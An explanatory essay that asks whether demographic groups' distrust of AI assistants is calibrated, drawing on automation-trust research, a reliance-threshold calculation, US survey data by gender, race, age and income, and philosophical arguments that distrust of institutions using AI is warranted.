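# Is group-level distrust of AI assistants calibrated, and should developers try to change it?

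## What it means for a group's distrust to be calibrated

People consult AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about medicine, law, money, schoolwork and jobs, and some demographic groups trust them less than others do. A group may be right to distrust them because they serve its members worse, or because the companies and institutions behind them have treated its members badly before. The group may also have the facts wrong and forgo help that would benefit its members. A campaign to raise trust would help people if their distrust is mistaken, but expose them to harm if it is warranted. Testing these explanations requires first defining what it means for a group's distrust to be right. That takes a little arithmetic, because two people can hold the same accurate view of an assistant and still do well to treat it differently.

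### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on automation such as autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three problems with how people use and design automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that operators stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and they traced much of this to false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a job without due regard for how people will then perform, so the fault is not always the user's.

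Relying on automation too much and relying on it too little have both caused harm. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trust and reliance often differ. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, and a clerk may distrust the software her employer bought but rely on it all day. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with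 AI advice, argues that trust scores are not a measure of appropriate reliance, which means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes good performance from bad. Suppose an assistant's accuracy ranges from 50 percent on some questions to 90 percent on others. Someone who expects it to be right 70 percent of the time on everything has the average right but can't tell which answers are more reliable. Specificity is how well trust reflects differences between the system's functions and changes over time. A person with functional specificity might trust an assistant to translate a letter but doubt the court cases it cites. If she also has temporal specificity, she revises her view when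 the company replaces the model. Calibrated trust therefore has to match how reliable a particular system is for a particular person on a particular kind of task.

"Distrust" here means an active expectation of poor or harmful treatment, which may be accurate. Someone who has never tried an assistant and has no view of it lacks trust but does not distrust it. Lee and See use the word differently, for trust that falls short of a system's capabilities, which would make all distrust miscalibrated by definition. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has a definition closer to the one used here: a person distrusts a system when she perceives that it cannot keep to a "contract", some particular thing it is supposed to do, and so declines to make herself vulnerable to it. On that account, her distrust is warranted if the system's actual untrustworthiness causes it. The test is whether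 her attitude would change if someone repaired the system.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be calibrated, or at the appropriate level, without being warranted. For example, a man who believes a baseless rumour that an assistant gets a quarter of medical questions wrong may happen to be exactly right. Distrust can also be warranted, in the everyday sense of having good grounds, without being calibrated. If a woman has years of good evidence that speech software mishears her accent, her distrust is warranted, but when a better version comes out it will be miscalibrated until she learns of the improvement.

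### What a person may distrust

Trust and distrust are always directed at something. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) distinguish a user's trust in the assistant from trust in the company that develops it. They ask whether each is competent and whether its interests or aims fit the user's. Questions about "AI" in general also cover at least two other things, the organisations that use AI on people and AI's effect on society. A woman who asks an assistant to explain her blood tests may doubt its answers. She may think the answers are good but distrust the company, which keeps a record of what she asked. She may have no objection to either but distrust the hospital, landlord or police force that runs AI on her without asking. Or she may find her own assistant excellent but expect AI to harm society, for instance by destroying jobs.

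Evidence about trust in one object does not settle questions about trust in another. Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people and found no reliable relationship between how much someone trusts people and institutions in general and how much they trust a specific person. In experiments with simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. Group differences in political trust are another reason not to infer a group's trust in one object from its trust in another. *Race & Political Trust* reports that the gap in trust in government between White Americans and racial and ethnic minorities has varied in size and direction, with minorities sometimes more trusting despite the country's history of discrimination.

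A reason to distrust one thing, such as a company, can still be a reason to distrust another, such as its assistant's answers. People infer how a system will perform from what they think it is for, and if a company profits from steering purchases, its users have a fair reason to doubt its assistant's product recommendations. That profit motive is much weaker evidence about whether the same assistant explains a lease correctly.

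The objects of distrust also differ in what a person can do about them. A user can decide whether to act on an assistant's answer. A patient doesn't get that choice when a hospital ranks its patients by algorithm, so her distrust of the algorithm is calibrated if her estimate of the harm is about right, whatever she then does. Manzini and colleagues draw on a philosophical tradition that would base such relationships on outside guarantees, like law and professional rules, so that people need less trust.

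### When relying pays

For the assistant's answers, a simple calculation gives the point at which relying becomes worthwhile. Let p be the probability that an answer is right. Let b be what a right answer gains the person and h what a wrong one costs her, both compared with her best alternative: asking a friend, paying a professional, working it out herself. The expected gain from relying is pb − (1 − p)h, and this is positive when

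p > h / (b + h).

The right-hand side is the user's reliance threshold. Suppose two people both know that the assistant is right 75% of the time (p = 0.75). For the first person, a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one brings benefit (h = b), so her threshold is 0.5 and she should rely on the assistant. For the second, a wrong answer does four times as much harm (h = 4b), so his threshold is 0.8 and he should not. If b is 1, relying on the assistant leaves her better off by 0.5 per question on average and him worse off by 0.25, so they are right to make different choices even though they share the same accurate belief about the assistant.

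*On the Reliability of Trusting* (James 2001) attributes a version of this formula to the sociologist James Coleman, who proposed in 1990 that one person trusts another when the odds of trustworthiness, p/(1 − p), exceed the ratio of potential loss to potential gain. Harvey James objected that such models leave out the alternatives to trusting. Measuring b and h against the best alternative meets that objection. *The threshold model revisited* describes a parallel in medicine, Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, under which doctors should treat when the probability of disease exceeds the point at which treating and not treating are equally good. Doctors also use a patient's threshold to infer how he weighs the possible errors. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy at a 20 percent risk of prostate cancer, but not below, reveals that he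 considers a missed cancer four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Another man may choose a different threshold without misunderstanding the risks. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* assumes that patients and clinicians have different thresholds.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) shows clearly how much the alternative matters. In its model, a person either accepts an AI's recommendation or does the task herself. A correct decision earns 1 and a mistake loses β. Doing the task herself succeeds with probability a and subtracts λ for time and effort. If the AI is right with probability p, accepting is worth p − (1 − p)β on average, and doing the task herself is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. She should accept when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β). This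 is the earlier threshold, h/(b + h), with the alternative written out. If β is 1 and λ is 0.2, someone who would be right 60 percent of the time alone has a threshold of 0.5, and someone who would be right 90 percent of the time has a threshold of 0.8. These are the two people from the earlier example, who now differ only in how well they do the task without the AI.

Higher stakes alone raise the first person's threshold only slightly in this model. If the harm done by a mistake rises from 1 to 9, her threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.58, because her own mistakes become more harmful too. It never rises above her own accuracy. High stakes justify turning down an assistant that is more accurate than the alternative only if its mistakes do more harm than the alternative's would, perhaps because someone who gets a bad answer from a lawyer has somebody to complain to, or if relying on the assistant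 has a downside of its own.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models an example of that second kind. When an evaluator penalises workers for visibly relying on AI, a worker will rationally ignore some recommendations that would have made her more accurate. A fixed penalty k for relying at all raises the threshold to (h + k)/(b + h). If b and h are both 1, a k of 0.6 raises it from 0.5 to 0.8. Distrust of the company can raise the threshold in the same way, since a user who expects the company to misuse her questions expects some harm each time she asks one, however good the answer.

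Disadvantage does not always justify more caution. People with little money or legal protection may suffer more from a wrong answer, which raises their threshold for trusting an assistant, but they may also have no doctor or lawyer to ask, which lowers it. According to *It's a Battle You Can't Win*, a study of class and trust among Black families, earlier sociological research on general trust found that higher-status people express less trust, and explained this by arguing that people with few alternatives have to depend on others. The study itself disputes that explanation. Either way, the net effect has to be determined case by case.

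### Three sources of a gap between groups

Two groups can differ in how much they rely on an assistant because of the accuracy they get from it (p), their stakes and alternatives (b and h), or a mistaken belief about p. In each row of the table below, members of group A rely on the assistant and members of group B do not. Where the table lists no belief, both groups know the true accuracy.

| Source of the gap | Group A | Group B | Is B's distrust miscalibrated? |
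|---|---|---|---|
| Different service | Accuracy 0.85, threshold 0.8 | Accuracy 0.75, threshold 0.8 | No |
| Different stakes or alternatives | Accuracy 0.75, threshold 0.5 | Accuracy 0.75, threshold 0.8 | No |
| Mistaken belief | Accuracy 0.75, threshold 0.5, believes 0.75 | Accuracy 0.75, threshold 0.5, believes 0.4 | Yes |

A group is miscalibrated only if its belief about the assistant's accuracy is mistaken, and the more trusting group may just as well be the mistaken one. If both groups had a threshold of 0.8 and group A believed the accuracy was 0.9, A would be relying on the assistant when it should not, and B would be better calibrated. Researchers who treat the more trusting group as the norm will miss this.

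Not every mistaken belief about an assistant's accuracy does harm. Someone who will use an assistant if its accuracy is above 0.5, and who estimates that accuracy at 0.6 when it is 0.75, is miscalibrated but still correctly decides to use it. People can also misjudge the alternative instead of the assistant. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that performed exactly as well as they did. This error leads to disuse, but better information about the aid's accuracy would not by itself correct it.

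Asking people how much they trust AI cannot separate these cases. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the United Kingdom judge 15 AI predictions about skin lesions, rating their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Participants could hardly tell the three apart. If people struggle to do so for a single prediction, a low score on a survey item about "AI" is poor evidence of what they believe about p. Separating the cases requires measuring how accurate the assistant is for each group, how accurate the group's members think it is, and how much its errors harm them.

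### From the group to its members

A group's average belief can be exactly right even when every member's belief is wrong. Suppose an assistant is right 75 percent of the time for everyone in a group. Half the members believe it is right 90 percent of the time and have a threshold of 80 percent, so they rely on it when they should not. The other half believe it is right 60 percent of the time and have a threshold of two thirds (h = 2b), so they refuse when they should rely. Every member makes the wrong choice, yet the average belief is 75 percent and half the group relies, both of which are correct for the group as a whole.

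The same problem exists within one person's decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a user who follows it two thirds of the time. Her accuracy is 100 percent if she overrides only its wrong answers, but 33.3 percent if she overrides only right ones. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes a benchmark that keeps the number of times a person followed the AI over her own judgment but reassigns them to the cases where following it offered the most benefit.

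Opposite errors also appear in real data. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and found that strong teams under-relied on the AI while weak teams over-relied on it. The averages hide this difference and suggest mild under-reliance overall, since teams missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities for help and let the AI mislead them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out correct.

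Sorting people into groups can also produce misleading patterns. Abascal and Baldassarri (2015), in *Love Thy Neighbor?*, reproduced an analysis that had found lower trust in ethnically diverse communities. They traced the association to differences in who lives where, since nonwhite Americans report lower trust and make up more of the population in diverse places. Many had taken the lower community average as evidence that living in a diverse place makes a person less trusting.

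A gap between two groups' average trust is also weak evidence of how much any one member trusts AI assistants. Suppose trust scores on a 100-point scale were normally distributed in both groups, with averages of 50 and 44 and a standard deviation of 20. A large survey would easily detect that difference. But if one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the less trusting group would have the lower score only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups were identical. Parasuraman and Riley found that large individual differences were a main obstacle to predicting whether an operator would use automation. Some of those differences are in how people learn. Lee and See report studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially as a machine's capability changed, while others' trust barely changed.

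## Which groups trust AI less, and what they distrust

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks the answers down by gender, race, age and income. The table shows percentages and leaves out people who expected equal good and bad effects or were not sure.

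| Group | Bad for society | Good for society | Bad for me | Good for me | Ever use a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40 | 16 | 31 | 23 | 49 |
| Men | 36 | 22 | 27 | 29 | 50 |
| Women | 43 | 11 | 33 | 17 | 47 |
| White | 43 | 15 | 33 | 21 | 46 |
| Black | 35 | 15 | 26 | 20 | 49 |
| Hispanic | 36 | 18 | 26 | 23 | 49 |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 24 | 30 | 20 | 41 | 70 |
| Ages 18–29 | 48 | 14 | 37 | 20 | 66 |
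| Ages 30–49 | 39 | 17 | 30 | 26 | 61 |
| Ages 50–64 | 38 | 18 | 28 | 24 | 42 |
| Ages 65 and over | 35 | 15 | 28 | 17 | 23 |
| Lower income | 40 | 14 | 32 | 17 | 41 |
| Middle income | 42 | 16 | 32 | 22 | 49 |
| Upper income | 33 | 23 | 24 | 34 | 66 |

Asian adults are the only group in the table who expect AI to do society more good than harm. Every other group leans negative, including men and people with high incomes, so a "less trusting" group in the United States is more pessimistic than an already pessimistic public.

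### Women and men

About twice as many women expect AI to be bad for them as expect it to be good (33 percent against 17), while men are almost evenly split. Women are also more likely than men to think AI is advancing too quickly (68 percent against 58).

Men and women are now about equally likely to have used a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 39 percent of men and 28 percent of women had used one in 2024. By 2026 the figures were 50 and 47 percent, which Pew treats as no real difference. (The two years are not perfectly comparable, because in 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots.) Men and women are equally likely to use ChatGPT, at 44 percent each, but men are more likely to use Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude. Men are also more likely to use chatbots daily (27 percent against 20) and to think that chatbots help their productivity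 (35 percent against 25).

So women's greater pessimism has not stopped them from trying chatbots, and the gap between women and men is smaller on a question closer to trust in an assistant's answers. In November 2025 the research organisation NORC asked 1,090 American adults how much they trust the information AI provides. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 46 percent of women and 54 percent of men had some or a lot of trust. Only 5 percent of all adults had a lot. NORC also asked whether AI would make society worse. In August, 51 percent of women and 52 percent of men thought it would, but in November the figures were 59 and 49 percent. A single survey of about a thousand people is weak evidence that any such gap is a settled trait of women or men.

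### Race and ethnicity

On Pew's general questions about AI, Black adults are less likely than White adults to expect AI to be bad for society (35 percent against 43) or for them personally (26 against 33). Many people assume that Black Americans distrust AI more than White Americans do, given the history of discrimination in medicine, policing and lending.

Black and White adults are about equally optimistic, though. In both groups, 15 percent expect AI to be good for society, and about a fifth expect it to be good for them personally. The groups differ mostly in how many people are undecided, which is a lack of trust rather than distrust. According to Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026), 27 percent of Black adults were not sure how AI would affect them personally, compared with 18 percent of White adults.

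Black adults also use chatbots at least as much as White adults, with 24 percent using them daily against 20 percent. They are slightly more likely to use chatbots for medical advice (21 percent against 18) and about twice as likely to use them for emotional support (15 percent against 7). These usage rates give no evidence that Black Americans are unusually averse to AI assistants.

Asian adults are the most positive by a wide margin and the heaviest users, with 47 percent using chatbots every day. They still stood out after Pew controlled for gender, age, income and education. Pew surveyed only Asian adults who speak English, so the estimate leaves out people with weaker English, who might have a worse experience with an assistant.

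NORC found no difference by race or ethnicity in trust in AI's information, but its categories may have hidden one. Its published breakdowns use only Hispanic, non-Hispanic White and "other". If its comparison of trust used the same three categories, it combined Black and Asian respondents, whose answers differ widely in Pew's data.

### Age, income and education

Groups cannot be ranked on a single scale of "trust in AI", and young adults are the clearest example. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group and are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society (48 percent) and for themselves (37 percent). But in NORC's survey, 55 percent of them trusted the information AI provides, as high a share as in any other age group. People aged 30 to 44 trusted it least, at 42 percent. Older people's reputation for distrust comes largely from inexperience. Only 23 percent of people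 aged 65 and over use a chatbot, but they are less likely than young adults to expect harm and more likely to be unsure.

The pattern is more regular for income and education, with less trust among people who have less of either. In Pew's survey, 32 percent of people with lower incomes expected AI to be bad for them and 17 percent expected it to be good, while among people with upper incomes 24 percent expected it to be bad and 34 percent good. NORC found that 35 percent of people earning under $30,000 a year trusted AI's information, compared with 58 percent of those earning $100,000 or more. The share was 41 percent among people with no education beyond high school and 61 percent among those with a bachelor's degree. These gaps of 23 and 20 points are more than twice the 8-point gap between men and women.

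### Health systems, diagnosis, policing and work

Respondents who are asked about AI in general have to decide for themselves what they are judging. The most distrustful groups are different in surveys that name a particular use of AI and the institution behind it.

*Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of 2,039 American adults on whether they trusted their health care system to use AI responsibly and to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. About 66 percent had low trust on the first question and 58 percent on the second. Nong and Platt then used a regression to estimate how strongly each respondent characteristic predicted trust with the others held constant.

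People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had lower odds of trusting the health system to use AI responsibly (an odds ratio of 0.66) and to protect them from harm (0.57). If 35 percent of patients who had never experienced discrimination trusted the system to use AI responsibly, an odds ratio of 0.66 would mean that about 26 percent of otherwise similar patients who had experienced it did. General trust in the health system had a larger effect, roughly quadrupling the odds of trusting its use of AI. Knowledge of AI made no detectable difference.

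This counts against the idea that distrustful patients simply don't understand the technology, but doesn't refute it, because Nong and Platt measured knowledge with one true-or-false item, on whether AI tools can be programmed to recommend treatments to doctors. Someone could answer correctly without knowing how often the tools err. The data also come from a single point in time, so they cannot show that discrimination caused the distrust. People inclined to distrust hospitals might be more likely both to perceive discrimination and to doubt a hospital's AI. Holding general trust in the system constant partly addresses this concern.

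Black respondents were no less trusting than White respondents, and were slightly more likely to trust the system to protect them from harm. But the analysis compared Black and White patients who had the same trust in the health system and gave the same answer about discrimination. Black patients could still trust less as a group if they experience discrimination more often. The result suggests that a patient's experiences predict distrust better than race does.

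Two other patterns differed from those in the general surveys. Women were less likely than men to trust the system to use AI responsibly, but no less likely to trust it to protect them from harm. People in households earning over $75,000 were also less likely than poorer people to trust the system to use AI responsibly, whereas NORC found the reverse for trust in information from AI.

Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked people to choose between AI and a doctor instead of rating their trust. In early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 2,675 American adults imagined that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea, and that their family doctor had offered a second opinion from either a human specialist or a clinic where an AI system would do all the medical analysis. With the sample weighted to match the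 US population, 47 percent chose the AI clinic.

The study's best-known result is that Black respondents had lower odds than White respondents of choosing AI, with an odds ratio of 0.73. When Robertson and colleagues adjusted only for the experimental conditions and demographics, the ratio was 0.84, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 0.73 when they also adjusted for trust in doctors, hospitals and AI companies, probably because Black respondents trusted AI companies more than White respondents did (57 percent against 49), and people who trusted AI companies were much more likely to choose AI. That trust partly offset whatever else made Black respondents reluctant. Black respondents were less likely to choose AI than White respondents who trusted AI companies just as much, but the evidence that they chose it less overall is weak.

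Native American respondents showed the opposite pattern, with the least trust in AI companies, at 44 percent, but higher odds than White respondents of choosing the AI clinic. Robertson and colleagues call this a puzzle and note that the Native American sample was the smallest and unusually old and conservative. A developer who measured only trust in AI companies would have wrongly predicted both groups' choices.

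The experiment also varied what the family doctor told the patient. The odds of choosing the AI rose by about half when the doctor said studies had proved it more accurate than specialists. There was no significant effect, overall or among Black respondents, when the doctor said its designers had tested it to make sure it was free of racial bias.

A small survey of Black women shows the sharpest contrast in attitudes to different uses of AI. *Beyond the blank slate* (Guillemet and Korpan, 2025), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, describes preliminary results from 58 respondents. It reports that 81 percent believed AI has many beneficial applications and 73 percent wanted to use it in their jobs, but only 15 percent supported its use by law enforcement and 6 percent thought organisations use it ethically. Women who reported harm from institutions were far more likely to mistrust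 AI, and Guillemet and Korpan conclude that mistrust of institutions is the main source of these women's scepticism.

The answers fit that reading, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The researchers recruited through community and personal networks and had not yet published the study. Even a random sample of 58 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and 6 percent of 58 is three or four people. The sample included no men or White women, so the survey also can't show that Black women trust AI less than anyone else. Pew found that about six in ten American adults lack confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so doubts about the companies are not limited to one group.

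National differences also depend on what the AI is for. *Beyond Positive Response Rates*, a study of European attitudes to AI at work, found that acceptance ranged from 16 to 67 percent depending on the application. People in the Nordic countries readily accepted AI that made work safer or more efficient but strongly rejected its use to monitor, evaluate or dismiss staff. People in France and several central European countries were more sceptical overall, particularly about recruitment, surveillance and data handling. A survey that asked only about automated dismissal would have made the Nordic countries look distrustful. Younger Europeans were more accepting of every workplace use, whereas young Americans are the most pessimistic about what AI will do to society.

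### Why women are more wary

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues tried to explain the gap between women and men. The 3,049 respondents in the United States and Canada belonged to a panel that people choose to join. Caltech, where one of the researchers works, says the data were collected in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release.

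Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports averages of 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men. The difference is about 11 percent, similar to the gap between the sexes in attitudes to international trade. But both averages are below the midpoint of 5, so the typical woman in the study was unsure whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and the typical man leaned slightly towards thinking they do not.

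The researchers proposed two causes, one of which is attitude to risk. They asked respondents to choose between a certain $1,000 and a 50 percent chance of $2,000, which are worth the same on average, and classed those who took the certain money as risk-averse. More women than men were risk-averse. Men and women who chose the gamble thought AI about equally risky, and the gap appeared only among the risk-averse.

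If women were warier only because more of them are risk-averse, risk-averse men and women should have given the same ratings, but they did not. A single gamble is a crude measure of risk aversion, so the women who took the certain money may have been more risk-averse than the men who took it, or something else may have added to their concern.

The researchers' other possible explanation is exposure, meaning how much a person stands to lose. United Nations University's *The AI Gender Trap* cites an analysis by the UN's International Labour Organization and a Polish research institute, which found that 9.6 percent of women's jobs in high-income countries are in the category at highest risk of automation, compared with 3.5 percent of men's. Clerical work accounts for much of this. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues mainly used education as a stand-in for exposure, reasoning that graduates can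 adapt more easily. People without a degree saw more risk in AI, and among them women's jobs were more exposed than men's.

Exposure cannot be the whole explanation either. Fortune (2026) reported that women saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to complement their jobs or to automate them. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a survey of about 1,150 people, men were more anxious than women about AI replacing jobs, while women scored higher on a scale labelled "technoparanoia" and on fear of machines revolting. These differences were all small, around 0.1 to 0.2 points, but they are not what one would expect if women's concern were mainly about employment.

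The strongest evidence for the risk explanation is an experiment in the same *PNAS Nexus* study. Participants read about a company considering generative AI, and the researchers varied the stated probability that adopting it would produce a net gain in jobs, from 100 to 30 percent. At 100 percent there was no gap between women's and men's support, but women's support fell faster as the probability fell. At 30 percent, women's support averaged 2.63 out of five, compared with 2.98 for men. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* quotes Magistro as saying "it really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty."

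This bears on calibration because men and women were given the same probability. If they accepted it, their different levels of support at 30 percent reflect how much a bad outcome matters to them, rather than a mistake about the odds. The gap disappeared when the net gain was certain, which counts against the explanation that women doubted they would share in a "net" gain, since a company can add engineers while cutting secretaries. That doubt should have left some gap even when the gain was certain.

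The experiment gave participants the odds, so it does not show that women and men hold the same beliefs when they have to judge the odds themselves. Women were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to answer that they don't know what AI's benefits are, so some of the everyday gap could come from a difference in information. The experiment was also about an employer's decision to adopt AI, not an assistant's answers.

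### Use when access is equal

Unequal access does not fully explain why women use generative AI less than men. In *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI*, Otis, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) combined 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and found this gap in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. They also collected new data showing that the gap remained when men and women had the same chance to try the technology. They offered more than 17,000 adults in Kenya guidance on getting access to ChatGPT, and women were still 13.1 percent less likely to take it up, according to Jackson (2025) in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*.

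So access does not fully explain the gap, but the rest is not necessarily due to distrust. Jackson lists several other reasons from the same research: women were less aware of AI tools, less confident in writing prompts, quicker to give up after a poor answer, and more likely to regard using AI at work or in school as cheating. None of these reasons involves expecting the assistant to treat them badly. A German study reported by the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform found that a gap of 8 percent remained after controlling for attitudes, skills, age, education, income and occupation.

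Three of the same researchers have since expanded the evidence to 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Ethier (2026), in *Harvard Research*, reports their overall finding that 47.8 percent of men and 39.3 percent of women use generative AI, so men's rate is 22 percent higher. The gap narrowed but has stayed at about 16 percent since early 2025.

Use by men and women looks more equal in OpenAI's own data. Among ChatGPT users whose names are typically masculine or feminine, the share with feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) puts it at over half in the first quarter of 2026. These figures leave out business and education accounts and depend on guessing gender from names, but they agree with Pew's finding that American men and women are equally likely to use ChatGPT. Much of the remaining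 difference seems to be in how much people use AI and which tools they choose. Ethier reports that women spend less time on the ten most visited AI tools and that the divide is widening for the most advanced products.

In Pew's survey, six in ten people who don't use chatbots named lack of interest as a major reason, more than named concerns about privacy or accuracy. Fewer than a third named not knowing how to use them. A group's low use of chatbots is therefore a poor measure of its distrust.

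### What the survey answers leave open

None of these surveys compared people's trust in AI with how reliable it is for them, so they can't show whether NORC's 8-point gap between women and men reflects miscalibration. If AI gives both sexes equally good information and deserves at least some trust, more women than men are missing out on its benefits. If it answers women's questions less well, both groups may be calibrated. If its information deserves little trust from anyone, women's lower trust is better calibrated. The answers are also ambiguous, since "some trust" could mean expecting 60 percent accuracy or 95 percent.

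It is also unclear what respondents have in mind. Pew asked people what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

Trust in AI is also linked to use. NORC found that 80 percent of people who use AI daily in their personal lives trust its information, compared with 20 percent of those who have never used it. Women were more likely than men never to have used it (42 percent against 33). A rough calculation from these figures suggests that this difference alone would produce a gap in trust of about 4 points, half the gap NORC found, even if women and men with the same experience of AI trusted it equally. But the surveys cannot show whether using AI led people to trust it or distrust kept them from using it.

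Pew's answers are also forecasts of the next 20 years, which nobody can yet check against what happens.

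## The case that the distrust is warranted

Nong and Platt found that patients who had experienced discrimination while seeking care were less likely to trust their health system's use of AI. Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that such distrust is justified. Their arguments would support more distrust than some groups report. Black Americans, for example, are less likely than White Americans to expect AI to be bad for them.

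### Distrusting a system that passes its tests

An AI system can meet every technical standard and still work against the people its owners want to trust it. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health insurer that uses software to estimate people's risk of future illness, then raises their premiums or refuses to cover them. Even if independent agencies have certified the software, a customer has reasons to distrust it. The insurer would profit from overestimating her risk, she can't see how the software reached its score, and she may believe a machine should never make such a serious decision.

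More accurate software might not help this customer either. The formula for the reliance threshold assumes that a right answer benefits the person. If she is seriously ill, a correct score raises her premium, and only an error in her favour would help.

Paaßen and colleagues think her distrust can be justified even if the insurer never overcharges anyone, because it has a real incentive to. Her distrust would then be warranted, but it would not be calibrated if she expects the insurer to overcharge her.

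In *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance*, Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about "socially applied AI", such as systems that allocate welfare. Experts assess whether these systems are trustworthy by checking, for instance, that error rates are similar across groups. A fraud detector could pass that check and still help a government take benefits away from poor people more efficiently. One example is SyRI, a Dutch algorithm for finding benefit fraud, which the authorities aimed at deprived neighbourhoods. Knowles and colleagues argue that because such software seems objective, the people who lose their benefits appear to deserve it.

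They also suggest that trustworthiness is partly subjective, because one person's distrust of a system may be as justified as another's trust in it. Different stakes explain this, so trustworthiness need not be subjective. Someone with savings can try a system and learn from a bad result, while someone who might lose her rent money needs stronger evidence first.

Paaßen and colleagues connect distrust to autonomy through the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. A sailor who chooses to cross the Atlantic takes a risk of meeting pirates, but for an enslaved person forced aboard, the same pirates are a danger, because that person did not choose the voyage. Likewise, a hospital that adopts an AI system takes a risk, but its patients face a danger. On this view, it makes little sense to ask the patients for trust, though as citizens they can question the hospital's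 actions. Their distrust protects their autonomy by giving them time to learn about a proposed use of AI and make an informed decision.

Paaßen and colleagues accept that useful systems will go unused in the meantime, but think the delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI given the record of discrimination, surveillance and data theft. That argument is reasonable when a city is considering surveillance software, but less convincing for a tenant who has no lawyer and a week to answer an eviction notice.

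Grasswick (2018), in *Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms*, argues that members of marginalised communities can suffer an injustice when experts produce powerful scientific knowledge in isolation from them and the social conditions for responsible trust are missing. Suppose an assistant gives Black patients excellent advice about kidney disease, but its developer has never published evidence that it does. A Black patient who distrusts the advice and ignores it may be reasoning responsibly and still lose something valuable. If Grasswick's argument extends to AI, the developer has wronged her by leaving her no good way to know that she could rely on the assistant.

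### Reasoning from an institution's record

These writers share a line of reasoning that leads from an institution's past to its AI:

1. Institutions such as hospitals, police forces, welfare agencies and technology companies have harmed members of this group, and some still do.
2. The same kinds of institution now build, buy and use AI.
3. A member of the group cannot inspect an AI system herself.
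4. The institution's record is therefore the best evidence she has of how its AI will treat her.

In *Rebuilding Trust* (2021), Ashwin, Agnew and other organisers of Queer in AI, a group that works to include queer people in the field, argue that researchers, companies and governments have long excluded marginalised groups from developing and overseeing technology, making it less useful or even harmful to those groups. Knowles and colleagues add that experience of a callous institution is "sufficient cause for distrust" of the AI it adopts, even for someone who has never encountered a biased AI system.

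There is ample evidence of past harm, such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and institutions of all these kinds do use AI. The inference depends more on whether people really have no better evidence than that record of harm.

*Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) discusses NarxCare, software that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Clinicians may believe its score over what a patient tells them about her own pain, and she has no effective way to learn what produced the score or to clear her record. She may have to keep going to the same hospital because she needs treatment, so her continued visits do not show that she trusts it. De Proost and Pozzi point out that being able to avoid an institution one distrusts is a form of power that disadvantaged people often lack.

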